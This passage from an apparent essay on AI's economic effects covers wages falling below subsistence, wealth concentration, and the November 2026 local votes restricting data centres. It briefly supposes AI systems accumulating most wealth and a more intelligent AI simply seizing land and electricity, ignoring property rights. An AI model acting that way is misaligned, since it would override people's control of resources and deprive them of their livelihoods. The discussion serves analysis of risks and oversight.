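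Whether wages fall therefore depends on whether technology improves fast enough to make up for the shortage of land. Barnett thinks it may for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew 1% a year, it would increase about 10¹²⁹-fold in 30,000 years, which he considers physically implausible.

In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because the workforce shrinks until wages recover. AI removes this floor if it can do the same work for less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett's rough guess is that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He is right that wages could logically fall that low. In Korinek's example, humans trade with machines and still cannot earn enough to live on.

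Low wages don't have to mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to live far better than today on investments and government payments. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where citizens make up about 6% of the workforce and receive generous benefits. They add that governments in rich countries now spend 15% to 35% of national income on social programmes, up from single digits in the early twentieth century. Their company wants to automate work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The comparison with Qatar supports their case only if humans keep political control, as Qatari citizens have.

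Even secure property rights might not preserve humanity's share. Trammell argued in the interview that whoever keeps saving instead of spending eventually owns most of the wealth. If AI systems, or people who only want to accumulate wealth, began with 1% of the world's total and their holdings grew 10% a year while everyone else's grew 5%, they would own half in about a century. The other guest, the economist Alex Imas, replied that rich people have historically spent their fortunes or given them away. This history is less reassuring about AI systems, which need not die or want to buy anything except more computing power.

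### Who decides the supply today

All these arguments assume that AI systems respect property rights. Korinek and Stiglitz state this assumption explicitly, and compare humans facing a much more intelligent AI to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. If AI could simply take land and electricity, neither a reservation nor a guaranteed income would protect anyone.

People currently control the supply, so they do not have to rely on AI's restraint. They build the power plants and chip factories and decide where data centres may go. Leading AI systems need sites that use as much electricity as a city. These sites are hard to hide and need permits, which gives local voters some power over them. The need for such large sites also makes it look much less likely that a student working in a garage might create the first superhuman AI. Korinek and Stiglitz gave that possibility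 in 2017 as one reason to doubt that anyone could stop AI progress.

American voters used that power on 3 November 2026. The broadcaster CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states (cited in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Voters sided against data centres in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

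Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five towns there approved outright bans, and four others, including Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, enough for about 14,000 H100 chips. In Sunbury, a developer wants to build on a farm field (Gearino 2026, *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*), so the dispute resembles the shared-land diagram quite closely. One Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

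Most of the voters' complaints were about shared resources. Trapnell lists water, electricity and land, along with noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, quotes an organiser in Florida who heard about utility bills at almost every door. Overall, 77% of voters opposed data centres, and citizens had started more than half of the measures. People objected to higher prices and local nuisances long before anyone's survival was at risk. Rising prices led them to restrict the supply, rather than pushing them out of the market as in the models.

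State and national governments have more influence than towns. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the newly elected governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a pause on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's newly elected senator, James Talarico, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost about $3.3 billion. US export controls already limit China's supply of chips.

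The local votes themselves will probably have little effect on the total supply. Some of the measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory. Ohio already has more than 200 working data centres, and its new bans apply to a small number of towns. A developer turned away from Sunbury can apply in the next county or in another country, and the chip factories will produce as many chips as before.
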